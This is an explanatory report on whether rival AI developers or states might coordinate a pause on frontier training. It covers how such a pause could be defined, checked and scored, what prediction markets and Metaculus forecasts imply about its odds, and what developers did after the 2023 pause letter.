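# Likelihood and duration of a coordinated pause on frontier AI training

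## What would count as a coordinated pause

A coordinated pause on frontier AI training is a halt that two or more rival developers or states keep at the same time, each because the others do, for a limited time or until stated conditions are met. Frontier training means training runs meant to produce a model more capable than any existing one. Supporters want time for safety research, security work and regulation. Opponents doubt that anyone could enforce a halt, or expect it to give the lead to whoever keeps training. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter to all AI labs. No group of rivals had carried out such a halt by early December 2026, although individual companies had stopped or postponed some of their own training that year.

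### How developers train a frontier model

Most frontier models are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and developers build them in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, a model learns from a very large dataset, mainly by predicting the next piece of text. This is the slowest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and it gives the model its basic abilities. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the developer gives the model tasks, such as programming problems, and rewards it for doing them well. RL and the other adjustments that follow pretraining are together called post-training. Inference means running a finished model, whether for users or for research.

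A halt on pretraining alone may let much of AI progress continue. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) pointed to growing evidence that larger pretraining runs were yielding smaller gains, and that companies were turning to models that "reason" at length during inference. Pretraining still matters, however. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put off its next pretraining run in November 2026, its chief executive Dario Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in competitive terms.

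Training at this scale needs a great many specialized chips. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives two thresholds that regulatory proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny: 10²⁵ FLOP for a single run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips. One AI chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, a realistic order of magnitude, would need more than 300 years to complete 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would meet the second threshold and complete the run in a little over a day at full rated speed, which real clusters do not sustain. The chips also need fast connections because they constantly exchange intermediate results.

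Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an op-ed by researchers who consider a global pause feasible, says training runs well beyond today's frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Very few suppliers make the machines that produce such chips, and only one, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. This is why plans for a halt usually start with hardware.

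The companies at the frontier in late 2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all American or American-owned, with Chinese developers some way behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's November essay in which he wrote that the US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger. If a pause leaves some developers out, leaders who stop for less time than their lead can still resume in front, while a longer stop gives the others time to catch up.

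### Five questions

People use the word "pause" for very different arrangements, which vary in who stops, what they stop, how long they stop for, who checks that they have stopped, and what ends the pause.

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked all key actors to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" but did not name anyone to verify it. Its closest thing to a condition for ending the pause was a general statement that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

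*Who stops* matters because competition is the main reason nobody stops. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* covers a July 2026 joint statement in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies said that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes a comment by Leo Gao of OpenAI that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

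A coordinated pause could cover different activities. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, distinguish between training, post-training and inference, each of which an authority may need to restrict. A ban on new training does little about a dangerous model that already exists, so the authority would have to restrict the model's use. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a broad pause, in which the law would temporarily stop all improvement of frontier models, including those that companies keep for internal use. One way to enforce this would be to make companies spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers.

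Many other proposals set a training limit, which is the size, in FLOP or another measure, above which an agreement forbids training. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer this kind of limit to a test of dangerous abilities because an inspector can measure computing power before the model exists, and because tests miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. They concede that a fixed limit permits more capable models every year, since algorithmic efficiency, the capability obtained per unit of computation, rises as methods improve. They propose an expert panel that revises the limit whenever a developer reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before.

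A pause can last a set number of weeks or be open-ended. Current proposals range from the letter's six months to the decade or more that the researchers in Mint consider sustainable, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

*Who checks* is a question of verification, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish it from rule-making and enforcement. They compare the three to taxes, where the tax code sets the rate, the employer withholds the money, and an auditor later checks the books. A company that pauses on its own usually fills all three roles. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on Anthropic's delay, makes this complaint, arguing that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. But it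 also concedes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing is some evidence that the company postponed the run, but much weaker evidence than an inspection would provide.

*What ends it* may be a date or a condition that somebody has to certify. Any pause can also end by breakout, a party's secret or open return to forbidden training. The other parties then have a response window, the time they have to act before the violator gains a decisive lead. *AI breakout time*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a higher training limit shortens this window. Existing models already help researchers build the next ones, so the last stretch toward dangerous capabilities should go faster than earlier ones. A violator who starts from a high limit has only that last stretch to cover. If this is right, rivals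 who agree to halt late need quicker detection than rivals who agree early. The argument depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the July statement treats a rapid acceleration of that kind as a real risk.

### Delays, pacing, construction bans and prohibitions

Delaying a model's release does not pause training. The company's own researchers can still use the unreleased model to build its successor, so progress may seem to have stopped from outside even as the frontier advances inside the company. Anthropic has taken a small step to address this. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using any model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable.

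A company's own pause does stop training, but only there. Its rivals owe it nothing in return, and it can resume when it likes.

Pacing means slowing frontier development through rules or waiting periods without stopping it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* quotes Amodei describing the aim as giving risk prevention "time to keep up". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports that he expects "progress will still seem fast". The July statement also falls under pacing, because its signatories asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing down and did not ask for a pause.

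Amodei has called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but TheZvi does not read this as a rejection of every possible pause. One of Amodei's objections, that authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first, applies to a halt by the United States or Anthropic alone but has little force against one that includes China. His other two objections, that the benefits are too large to forgo and that companies can build AI safely, would count against any pause. TheZvi wanted him to state outright whether he would favor a pause that covered every relevant party.

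Limits meant to pace AI development can also pause it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed rising limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that under the plan, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The rule would barely slow a developer with good safeguards, but one that reached a threshold without them would have to stop. If all the leading developers were stuck at the same threshold, the result would amount to a coordinated pause.

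A ban on data-center construction would limit the growth of computing power but not how existing computing power is used. Companies could keep training in the data centers they have, and the ban would also restrict inference for ordinary customers. Barnett and colleagues describe a similar measure, a moratorium on producing new AI chips, whose main advantage is that rival states could easily verify it. Mint proposes a narrower version that would end production only of chips suited to training and gradually retire the old ones. This would halt training, but only over time.

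A permanent prohibition has no provision for ending it and usually forbids a result, such as superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), whereas a pause temporarily forbids an activity. Long bans with an end date fall between the two. Barnett and colleagues review one plan that would bar superintelligence for two decades, though they themselves want any halt to be reversible once safety is assured.

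### Three invented cases

The table applies the five questions to three hypothetical halts.

| | One firm delays a run by six weeks | All US firms stop by law | The US and China cap run size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops | One company | Every developer under US law | Developers in both countries |
| What stops | One pretraining run | All frontier training, including internal models | Runs above the training limit |
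| For how long | Six weeks, or longer if the firm wishes | The term set in the law | As long as both governments keep to it |
| Who checks | The firm | A US regulator | Each state, or inspectors both accept |
| What ends it | The firm's own judgment | Expiry, repeal or a certified safety standard | An agreed condition, withdrawal or breakout |

The single firm's delay is an uncoordinated pause. The US law produces a coordinated pause among companies, since each can stop knowing that its domestic rivals must stop too. It may also be legally safer than a voluntary agreement. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese edition of the article on the November proposals, reports that competitors who agree among themselves to slow down could face accusations of running a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether joint slowdowns are lawful. The US law does not coordinate a pause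 between states, however, and Chinese developers could catch up within a year, based on Amodei's estimate of the gap.

Whether the US–China cap counts as a coordinated pause depends on where the two governments set the limit. A cap at or below the size of the largest existing training runs would stop developers from reaching new capabilities through scale alone. A cap at ten times that size would let them keep scaling up for some time, so it would count as pacing at most.

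### Leakage, and why likelihood and length are not enough

Leakage is the share of normal progress that continues during a pause, and it has three channels. The first is hidden training. A small run on one computer may be impossible to detect, as the researchers in Mint admit, but hiding a frontier-scale run would mean disguising a huge number of chips for a long time. The second is progress by companies or countries outside the agreement. The third is work below the training limit, where researchers can still improve methods and refine existing models. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* traces current progress to better chips, longer runs on more chips, and better algorithms, and a cap on run size directly blocks only the second of these. Even Anthropic's delay leaks in this way, because smaller-scale research continues. Amodei says in UA.News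 that this research will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all.

If developers do not make up ground afterwards, a halt delays progress by its length multiplied by one minus the leakage, which is the share of normal progress that continues during the halt. A twelve-month halt with 40% leakage delays progress by about seven months. If a single firm halts for six weeks, leakage across the field is close to 100%, because rivals within a few months of it keep training.

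The calculation also has to include likelihood, because the terms that make a halt easier to achieve also tend to make it short or let more progress continue. One company can delay a run on its own, whereas a strict cap between the US and China requires two governments to accept inspection and forgo a possible lead. In an invented example, one halt has a 30% chance of happening, lasts six months and lets half of normal progress continue, which gives an expected delay of 0.9 months. Another has a 5% chance, lasts five years and lets a fifth of normal progress continue, which gives an expected delay of 2.4 months, more than twice as long even though the halt is one-sixth as likely. A forecast of "a pause" can therefore mean very little without its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecasting question or market resolves yes or no.

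## Forecasting questions and market prices

Four platforms publish odds on a halt of AI training. On Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A contract that costs 40 cents therefore implies a 40% chance, as Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* explains. Manifold works the same way but uses play money called mana, written Ṁ. Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of betting, and the site publishes the median and later scores each user for accuracy.

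### The odds

The longest forecasting record is for a pause by a single company. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all*, a question about large training runs, opened in March 2024 and ran to the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* copies its wording and settles the same way. Since December 2024, Kalshi has offered a broader contract on whether any of four companies will pause research before 2027. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* and ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026), which republish Kalshi's prices, listed it at 13% and 10% respectively in early June 2026. The highest price by far was on Polymarket, where traders gave Anthropic a 40% chance of pausing training within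 three weeks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

A joint step by several companies is closer to a coordinated pause. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) covered a shared commitment to constrain AI capabilities, though it would have resolved yes on a statement alone.

The most direct question about states is whether the US and China will agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029, which Metaculus listed beside *US restricts compute before 2026?*. Two older Metaculus questions, both in a collection called *Forecasting AI Futures*, are about a US–China treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. One asks whether such a treaty will be "signed by" the two countries (*Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed*), and the other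 asks whether they will be "party to" one (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*). The only market on a wider ban is Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.

| Who would stop | Question | Platform | Odds by date | Forecasters or money | What counts as yes |
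|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic pauses large runs before 2026 | Metaculus | January 2025: 4%; mid-2025: 2.5%; November 2025: 0.1% | 81; 85; 133 forecasters | One of them announces a pause of all runs above a certain size, citing safety; any length |
| One company | The same | Manifold | Late 2024: 12%; later: 4% | 57; 59 traders | The same |
| One company | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses research before 2027 | Kalshi | June 2026: 10–13% | $27,258 traded by February 2026 | A safety pause of any AI training, development or research |
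| One company | Anthropic pauses training by the end of October 2026 | Polymarket, in 24/7 Wall St. | October 10, 2026: 40% | No figure in Polymarket's post | Anthropic "pauses AI training"; no rules in the post |
| Several companies | Three or more labs commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 | Metaculus | Mid-2025: 10%; November 2025: 0.5% | 59 forecasters in November | A joint statement |
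| US and China | Agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Metaculus | June 2026: 9% | 144 forecasters | An agreement between the two that limits frontier development |
| US and China | "Party to" an AI treaty before 2030 | Metaculus | 2024: 20%; July 2025: 19%; October 2025: 16% | 22 forecasters in October | A treaty that controls or monitors AI development |
| US and China | AI treaty "signed by" both before 2030 | Metaculus | 2024: 35%; October 2025: 26% | 26 forecasters in October | The same kind of treaty |
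| Many states | Moratorium by the end of 2033 | Manifold | March 2026: 23% | 9 traders, Ṁ3,300 | An enforced halt or strict limit, by all major powers or by a coalition ready to coerce the rest |

The deadlines range from three weeks to almost eight years, which makes the raw prices hard to compare. If the chance of a halt stays constant over time, a price *p* with *t* years left is equivalent to a yearly chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*t*). The 9% for a US–China agreement comes to a little under 4% a year, and the 23% for a moratorium to a little over 3%. Kalshi's 10–13% covered only seven months, so it comes to 17–21% a year. Polymarket's 40% comes to about 16% a week.

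Part of that difference comes from timing, because the lower prices predate the company pauses of August to November 2026 and Polymarket's comes from the middle of them. But even in June, the rate for a stop at one company was about five times the rate for an agreement between the US and China. The moratorium rate looks too high beside the others. A ban that binds the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom should be much harder to reach than an agreement between two of them, yet the two rates are almost the same. The Manifold rules do allow one route without Chinese consent, in which a US-led coalition coerces everyone else, but the nine traders may not have thought hard about the number.

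The same arithmetic explains most of the fall in the Metaculus lab question. A 4% chance over all of 2025 shrinks to about 2% by midyear and 0.5% by mid-November if nothing else changes. Forecasters were at 2.5% and 0.1% at those points. So they did not become more skeptical of a pause during the first half of 2025, and the 0.1% covered only the last few weeks of that year.

### One halt under several sets of rules

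Under its full terms, Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract pays out if any of the four companies, which include OpenAI, has paused "development or training on any model", or "any other AI research", for safety reasons. The terms set no minimum length for the pause. If OpenAI stopped training with one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and gave safety as its reason, the contract would settle as yes even if its pretraining runs continued, as long as an OpenAI release or a *New York Times* report documented the stop.

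The same event would count as no on the Metaculus question, because the pause has to cover all training runs above a certain size and the pretraining runs never stopped. If OpenAI had stopped all its large runs, even for just those two weeks, Metaculus would have counted that as a yes too.

The item worded most like a coordinated pause is in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a long list of predictions for the year. It predicts a capabilities pause of at least a month, which the list's creator defines as an agreement between frontier companies not to advance capabilities. A month in which those companies release no new models does not count. OpenAI's hypothetical stop would not qualify because it would be too short and would not involve an agreement between companies. A five-week joint halt of all large runs by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would resolve this item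 as yes, along with the Kalshi and Metaculus questions. The moratorium market would still resolve as no because it requires state policy and enforcement, which companies alone cannot provide.

Anthropic's six-week delay of a pretraining run is harder to classify than either of these. A trader holding "no" on Kalshi could argue that a company cannot pause a run it has not begun. The delay might fit the Metaculus wording better, if the postponed run was the only one above the size threshold and the company cited safety. So a question with a narrower definition is not always less likely to resolve yes.

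Another Manifold question concerns a "significant global slowdown" by the end of 2027 and requires two of three conditions: a formal agreement among at least three of the top five AI-producing countries, voluntary slowdowns by at least three of the top five labs, or heavy regulation in at least three of those countries. A complete halt to training by all five labs would meet only one of these conditions. The slowdown must also result from advocacy by the AI safety community, so the question could resolve no even if governments ordered a halt for military reasons.

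At the other extreme, strict limits on computing power count in the moratorium market if they are clearly meant to prevent AGI. A cap set at several times the computing power of today's largest training run could qualify, although at first it would amount only to pacing.

The Kalshi terms are broad enough that any joint safety halt including one of the four companies would settle the contract as yes, so such a halt can be no more likely than a yes. If the June price was right, the chance of a coordinated safety halt by the leading US companies by the end of 2026 was at most 10–13%, and presumably a good deal lower.

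In January 2026, a trader complained on the market page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, that companies "routinely pause development and delay the release of models over safety concerns". A literal reading of the terms supports him and implies that the contract should have cost close to a dollar. The low price suggests that traders were betting on a narrower event, a pause prominent enough for the *New York Times* to report it as one. Longterm Wiki describes the contract in much the same way.

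### Signing a treaty and joining it

A small difference in wording between the two US–China treaty questions produced very different forecasts. In 2024, forecasters gave a 35% chance that a treaty would be "signed by" both countries before 2030, and a 20% chance that both would be "party to" one. The figures were 58% and 30% for 2035, and 70% and 37% for 2040.

Some gap makes sense because a state that signs a treaty usually becomes a party only when it ratifies, which in the United States takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that has advised the US government on AI risk, told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the need for ratification makes a treaty "a non-starter". If ratification explains the whole gap, the 2024 figures imply that a signed treaty would have a 57% chance of entering into force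 for both countries by 2030 (20 divided by 35). The October 2025 figures of 16% and 26% imply 62%. The ratio is fairly steady, which counts in the forecasters' favor, but anyone who shares Harris's view of the Senate would expect it to be much lower.

But the comparison rests on very few people. By October 2025, only 22 had answered one question and 26 the other, and they were not necessarily the same people. If three more people joined the group of 22 and all gave high numbers, the median would rise from the midpoint of the 11th and 12th lowest forecasts to the 13th, which could be several points higher if the group disagrees widely. The median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. On the lab question, which many more people answered, the January 2025 median was 4% but the mean was 6.7%, so a minority must have thought a pause far more likely than 4%.

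Metaculus figures for a US–China AI treaty by 2030 have ranged from 16% to 35%. None of them is the probability of a halt, because a treaty that only required both countries to report their largest training runs would monitor AI development and so count as yes. The later question on *limiting* frontier development excludes such a treaty. Its 9% forecast is lower as a result, though its earlier deadline may also contribute.

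The word "agreement" is also ambiguous. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement. A similar joint declaration about large training runs could slow both countries down, yet people could still dispute how to resolve the question. Manifold's list for 2026 avoids this ambiguity by requiring a legally binding text with at least three signatories, but that also excludes a deal between the United States and China alone.

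### Small stakes and long waits

Very little money has been traded at these prices. Traders exchanged $27,258 on the Kalshi contract in its first fourteen months, according to the Longterm Wiki page. ClearMarket's June total was lower, at about $5,000, so the two figures cannot both be right if they count the same thing. ClearMarket also recorded only $4 of trading in the day before its reading. With so little trading, the difference between ClearMarket's 10% and Solflare's 13% may be no more than the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask.

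By comparison, CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reports $6 million on a single Polymarket contract about when Anthropic would list its shares. Kalshi as a whole handled $141.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *Polymarket Lays Off Employees and Ends Contractor Deals*. Traders who follow AI have mostly bet on which company's model will top a ranking at the end of the month, a question that resolves within weeks.

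The amounts are even smaller on Manifold. Traders had moved a total of Ṁ3,300 on the moratorium market, less than the Ṁ4,000 that four new users receive for joining. The probability on Manifold's version of the lab question fell from 12% to 4% between two readings, while the number of traders rose from 57 to 59 and about Ṁ5,000 changed hands. Metaculus forecasters were already at 4% in January 2025, shortly after the 12% reading, so the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about three.

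Distant deadlines make such errors last longer, because traders earn little by correcting them. If the moratorium market used real dollars, a trader certain that no moratorium will come could buy "no" for 77 cents and collect a dollar in January 2034. That is a gain of 30%, but only 3.4% a year over almost eight years. A trader who believes the true chance is 10% could expect about 2% a year. Both might do as well with a savings account, so the price of "yes" can stay too high for years even if most traders know it is too high. This bias affects all long-dated contracts on unlikely events, which is a reason to treat 23% as an overestimate.

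The cost of waiting for settlement cannot explain the Kalshi price in June. A buyer of "no" at 90 cents stood to gain 11% in seven months, a very good return on something close to certain. Few people took the offer, which suggests that others doubted "no" was close to certain or worried about how Kalshi would settle the contract. Large traders also had little reason to take part, because Kalshi may question a single member's position once it reaches $25,000, and there was hardly anyone to trade with.

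### Who decides that a pause has happened

Kalshi's full terms accept releases from the four companies as well as reporting by the *New York Times*, but the summary on the market page names only the newspaper. If a company announced a brief training stop in a blog post and the *Times* did not report it, the full terms would point to yes and the summary to no. The full terms also let Kalshi review an outcome at its sole discretion and set the payouts if it cannot determine the result.

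Both exchanges have had trouble settling contracts on much simpler events. After the 2026 Super Bowl, traders argued over whether Cardi B's dancing on stage was a "performance". Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reports that Polymarket decided it was, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds. *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* reproduces an email in which Kalshi admitted settling football contracts in error and promised the winners their full dollar. It is much harder to judge whether a company "paused" training "for safety reasons", particularly when the company also had commercial or technical reasons to wait. The available Kalshi prices predate the company pauses of late 2026, so they don't show how traders or Kalshi's staff judged those pauses.

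Polymarket's 40% deserves the most caution. 24/7 Wall St. takes it from a single Polymarket post on X and says investors can't ignore a figure that high because real money is at risk, but doesn't say how much. A 40% chance that Anthropic would stop some training for some time would be modest if the contract's terms were as broad as Kalshi's, but extraordinarily high if the contract required a stop of all large runs. Polymarket's posts are also a poor source in general. A *New York Times* review found hundreds of false or misleading posts, according to a Wikipedia passage in Omni's *Kristersson har gått om Andersson hos Polymarket*.

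Even an accurately reported price applies only to the moment it was recorded. Hindustan Times reports that after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a series of posts by Elon Musk sent a contract on his company's Grok model up more than 500% within hours, and that it then lost nearly all of the gain. Anthropic put off its next pretraining run in November, after the October deadline. A trader who correctly predicted a delay but expected it a few weeks too early would have gained nothing from it on the contract with that deadline.

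### Track record

So far the forecasters who expected no pause by a given date have mostly been right. There was no treaty by the start of 2025, and Metaculus resolved its question on US compute restrictions before 2026 as no. None of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had halted all large training runs by the end of 2025. According to the background notes on a Manifold question about tech companies, the companies are adding safeguards and a pause in development "has not occurred".

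The community's high score on the 2025 part of the "party to" question is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Metaculus gave the community a baseline score of 98.2, which corresponds to a forecast of about 99% on no treaty. A forecaster who gives probability *p* to what actually happens earns 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), so a 50% forecast earns zero and certainty earns 100. The community's peer score, which compares it with the individual forecasters, was only 1.0 because the question was easy and nearly everyone got it right.

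Three questions that resolved no are also too few to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. Even if each event had a 20% chance, far above the Metaculus medians, there would be about a 50% chance that none of them happened, assuming they are independent. Testing whether 4% was too low or too high would require dozens of similar questions, including some that resolved yes.

The company pauses that began in August 2026 are a harder test, and the Kalshi traders did not do especially well on it. On a plain reading of the full terms, the market resolves yes if a company stops some of its training for safety reasons. Two months before the pauses, traders put the chance of that happening by the end of the year at roughly one in eight to one in ten. A single surprise does not prove the price wrong, but with four dollars of daily trading, prices could hardly have reflected whatever informed people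 knew in June.

Kalshi also bars employees of the four AI companies and of the *New York Times* from trading the contract, along with anyone who has important non-public information about it. This protects other traders from losing to insiders. It also keeps out knowledge that would make the price more accurate, a point Scott Alexander makes about insider trading in general in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

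### Reasons to take the numbers seriously

Alexander nevertheless makes a strong case for big prediction markets. He cites a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power, in which several thousand people had invested $6 million. He thinks its price was probably the most accurate estimate anyone could make with existing knowledge. He also believes the exchanges have handled disputed outcomes about as well as they could. But his argument depends on the size of the market, and the pause contracts are hundreds of times smaller.

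A more modest defense applies to small markets and Metaculus questions. A forecaster who exaggerates loses money or points, whereas a campaigner for a pause or a chief executive warning about China loses nothing by being wrong. The forecasts are also broadly coherent. Longer deadlines get higher odds than shorter ones, signing a treaty gets higher odds than ratifying it, and a treaty that might only monitor AI gets higher odds than one that limits it. People who answered at random, or in line with their hopes, would not produce this pattern so regularly.

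*Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, an essay from July 2026, begins with deep doubt that governments will do much to delay AI, partly because of political polarization in Washington and competition with China. It then treats prediction market prices as a possible sign that a slowdown could come anyway. Those prices are weak evidence, because few people trade on the pause questions. A change in a price may still be informative when its level is not, provided that the rules stay the same and more than a handful of people are trading.

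The most useful improvement would be a question that defines a coordinated pause as a halt to all frontier training by at least two rival developers, with a minimum length and a named judge. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that markets and Metaculus cover only a small set of general questions and that people are tempted to exploit the resolution criteria. He expects AI forecasters to fill the gap, because they already match or beat the best humans on conventional questions and can answer a custom one without waiting for a crowd. He acknowledges that their performance on less conventional questions is still unknown. They would also have little history to learn from, because no group of rivals has ever carried out such a halt.

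## What developers did after the 2023 pause letter

The closest thing to a trial of a coordinated pause is the six months after March 22, 2023, the date on the Future of Life Institute's open letter. The institute asked for a verifiable pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for a government moratorium if that failed. Much of what developers did afterwards is public, so the letter works as a rough natural experiment.

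The letter's effect on developers is hard to isolate for two reasons. Every developer received the same appeal, so there is no comparison group. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 eight days before the letter. The model both alarmed the public and attracted investors, so it could have been the reason if developers slowed down or sped up that spring. It is easier to establish whether anyone stopped a training run.

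### Who signed and who refused

A week after the letter's date, Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that it had more than 1,100 signatories. The count passed 27,000 by early May and 30,000 by September. Some early names were fake, because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check signatures. The real signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the text; the economist Daron Acemoglu; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; Elon Musk; and Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive of Metaculus.

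Very few of the signatories had a frontier training run to stop. Three research scientists at DeepMind signed, including a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, but no chief executive of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta appears among the prominent signatories. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who both headed smaller AI companies, did sign. Stability AI released language models in April 2023, but they were far too small for the letter to cover.

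OpenAI's Sam Altman gave the fullest reply from a company that the letter covered. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him telling an audience at MIT on April 13 that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also complained that an early draft wrongly said OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and that the letter did not address safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. But he agreed with parts of it, according to Business Insider, and pointed out that OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months after training it and before releasing it.

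Others refused to sign the letter, for opposite reasons. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he disagreed with its premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt.

Altman's complaint about nuance had some basis, because the letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested setting a threshold based on the total computation used in a training run. But OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so a rival could not have known whether its own run exceeded GPT-4's.

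The institute thought the companies might privately welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. But it gave them no way to pledge to stop only if their rivals also stopped, which was the pledge that would have mattered most.

### What they trained and released

Google is the clearest case of a developer carrying on. At its developer conference on May 10, seven weeks after the letter, chief executive Sundar Pichai introduced a new language model, PaLM 2, and said its successor, Gemini, was still in training. Google (2023) also announced A3, a line of machines it described as purpose-built to train and run the most demanding models. Axios' *Google debuts latest AI model, updated chatbot, Pixel devices* (2023) shows that the company had a great deal at stake, describing its plans to put AI-generated answers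 into its search results and sell advertising alongside them.

| Date in 2023 | What happened | Relation to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Musk registers xAI in Nevada | A future signatory founds a new AI developer |
| April 13 | Altman says OpenAI is not training GPT-5 | Matches the request, if true |
| May 10 | Google releases PaLM 2 and says Gemini is in training | The release is outside the request; the Gemini run is probably inside it |
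| May 16 | Altman tells the US Senate that OpenAI has no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months | Covers the rest of the letter's term |
| Early June | Altman says OpenAI is "nowhere close" to starting GPT-5 | The same |
| July 11 | Anthropic releases Claude 2 | Outside the request, as a finished model weaker than GPT-4 |
| July 12 | Musk announces xAI publicly | A new competitor enters during the proposed pause |
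| July 18 | Meta releases Llama 2 for anyone to download | Outside the request, as a finished model weaker than GPT-4 |
| August 23 | Nvidia reports quarterly data-center revenue of $10.3 billion, up 171% in a year | Developers and cloud companies are buying far more AI chips |
| September 22 | Six months have passed since the letter's date | No developer has announced a pause in response |

The releases are weak evidence about training, because a model that came out in July could have finished training before March. GPT-4 itself had finished training more than six months before its release. The letter also placed no limits on existing products, and a developer could have released a new model every month and still complied, provided that it was not training anything stronger than GPT-4.

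The Gemini run is much better evidence because Google confirmed it in May, during the proposed pause. Google presented Gemini as its next-generation model, and the institute wanted developers to stop before they found out how strong such a system would be. A defender of Google could still dispute whether the run broke the letter's terms, because Google never published how much computation it used and the finished model did not overtake GPT-4 on the best-known index of capabilities, though nobody could have known that result in May.

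Musk registered xAI about two weeks before the letter's date and announced it when the proposed pause had ten weeks left. This did not violate the letter's terms, because xAI was new and had no large model. But it shows that someone could sign the letter while preparing to join the race, and that a pause limited to existing leaders would have given a newcomer time to catch up. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, speculatively estimates that training it took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times its equally speculative estimate for GPT-5.

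### OpenAI and GPT-5

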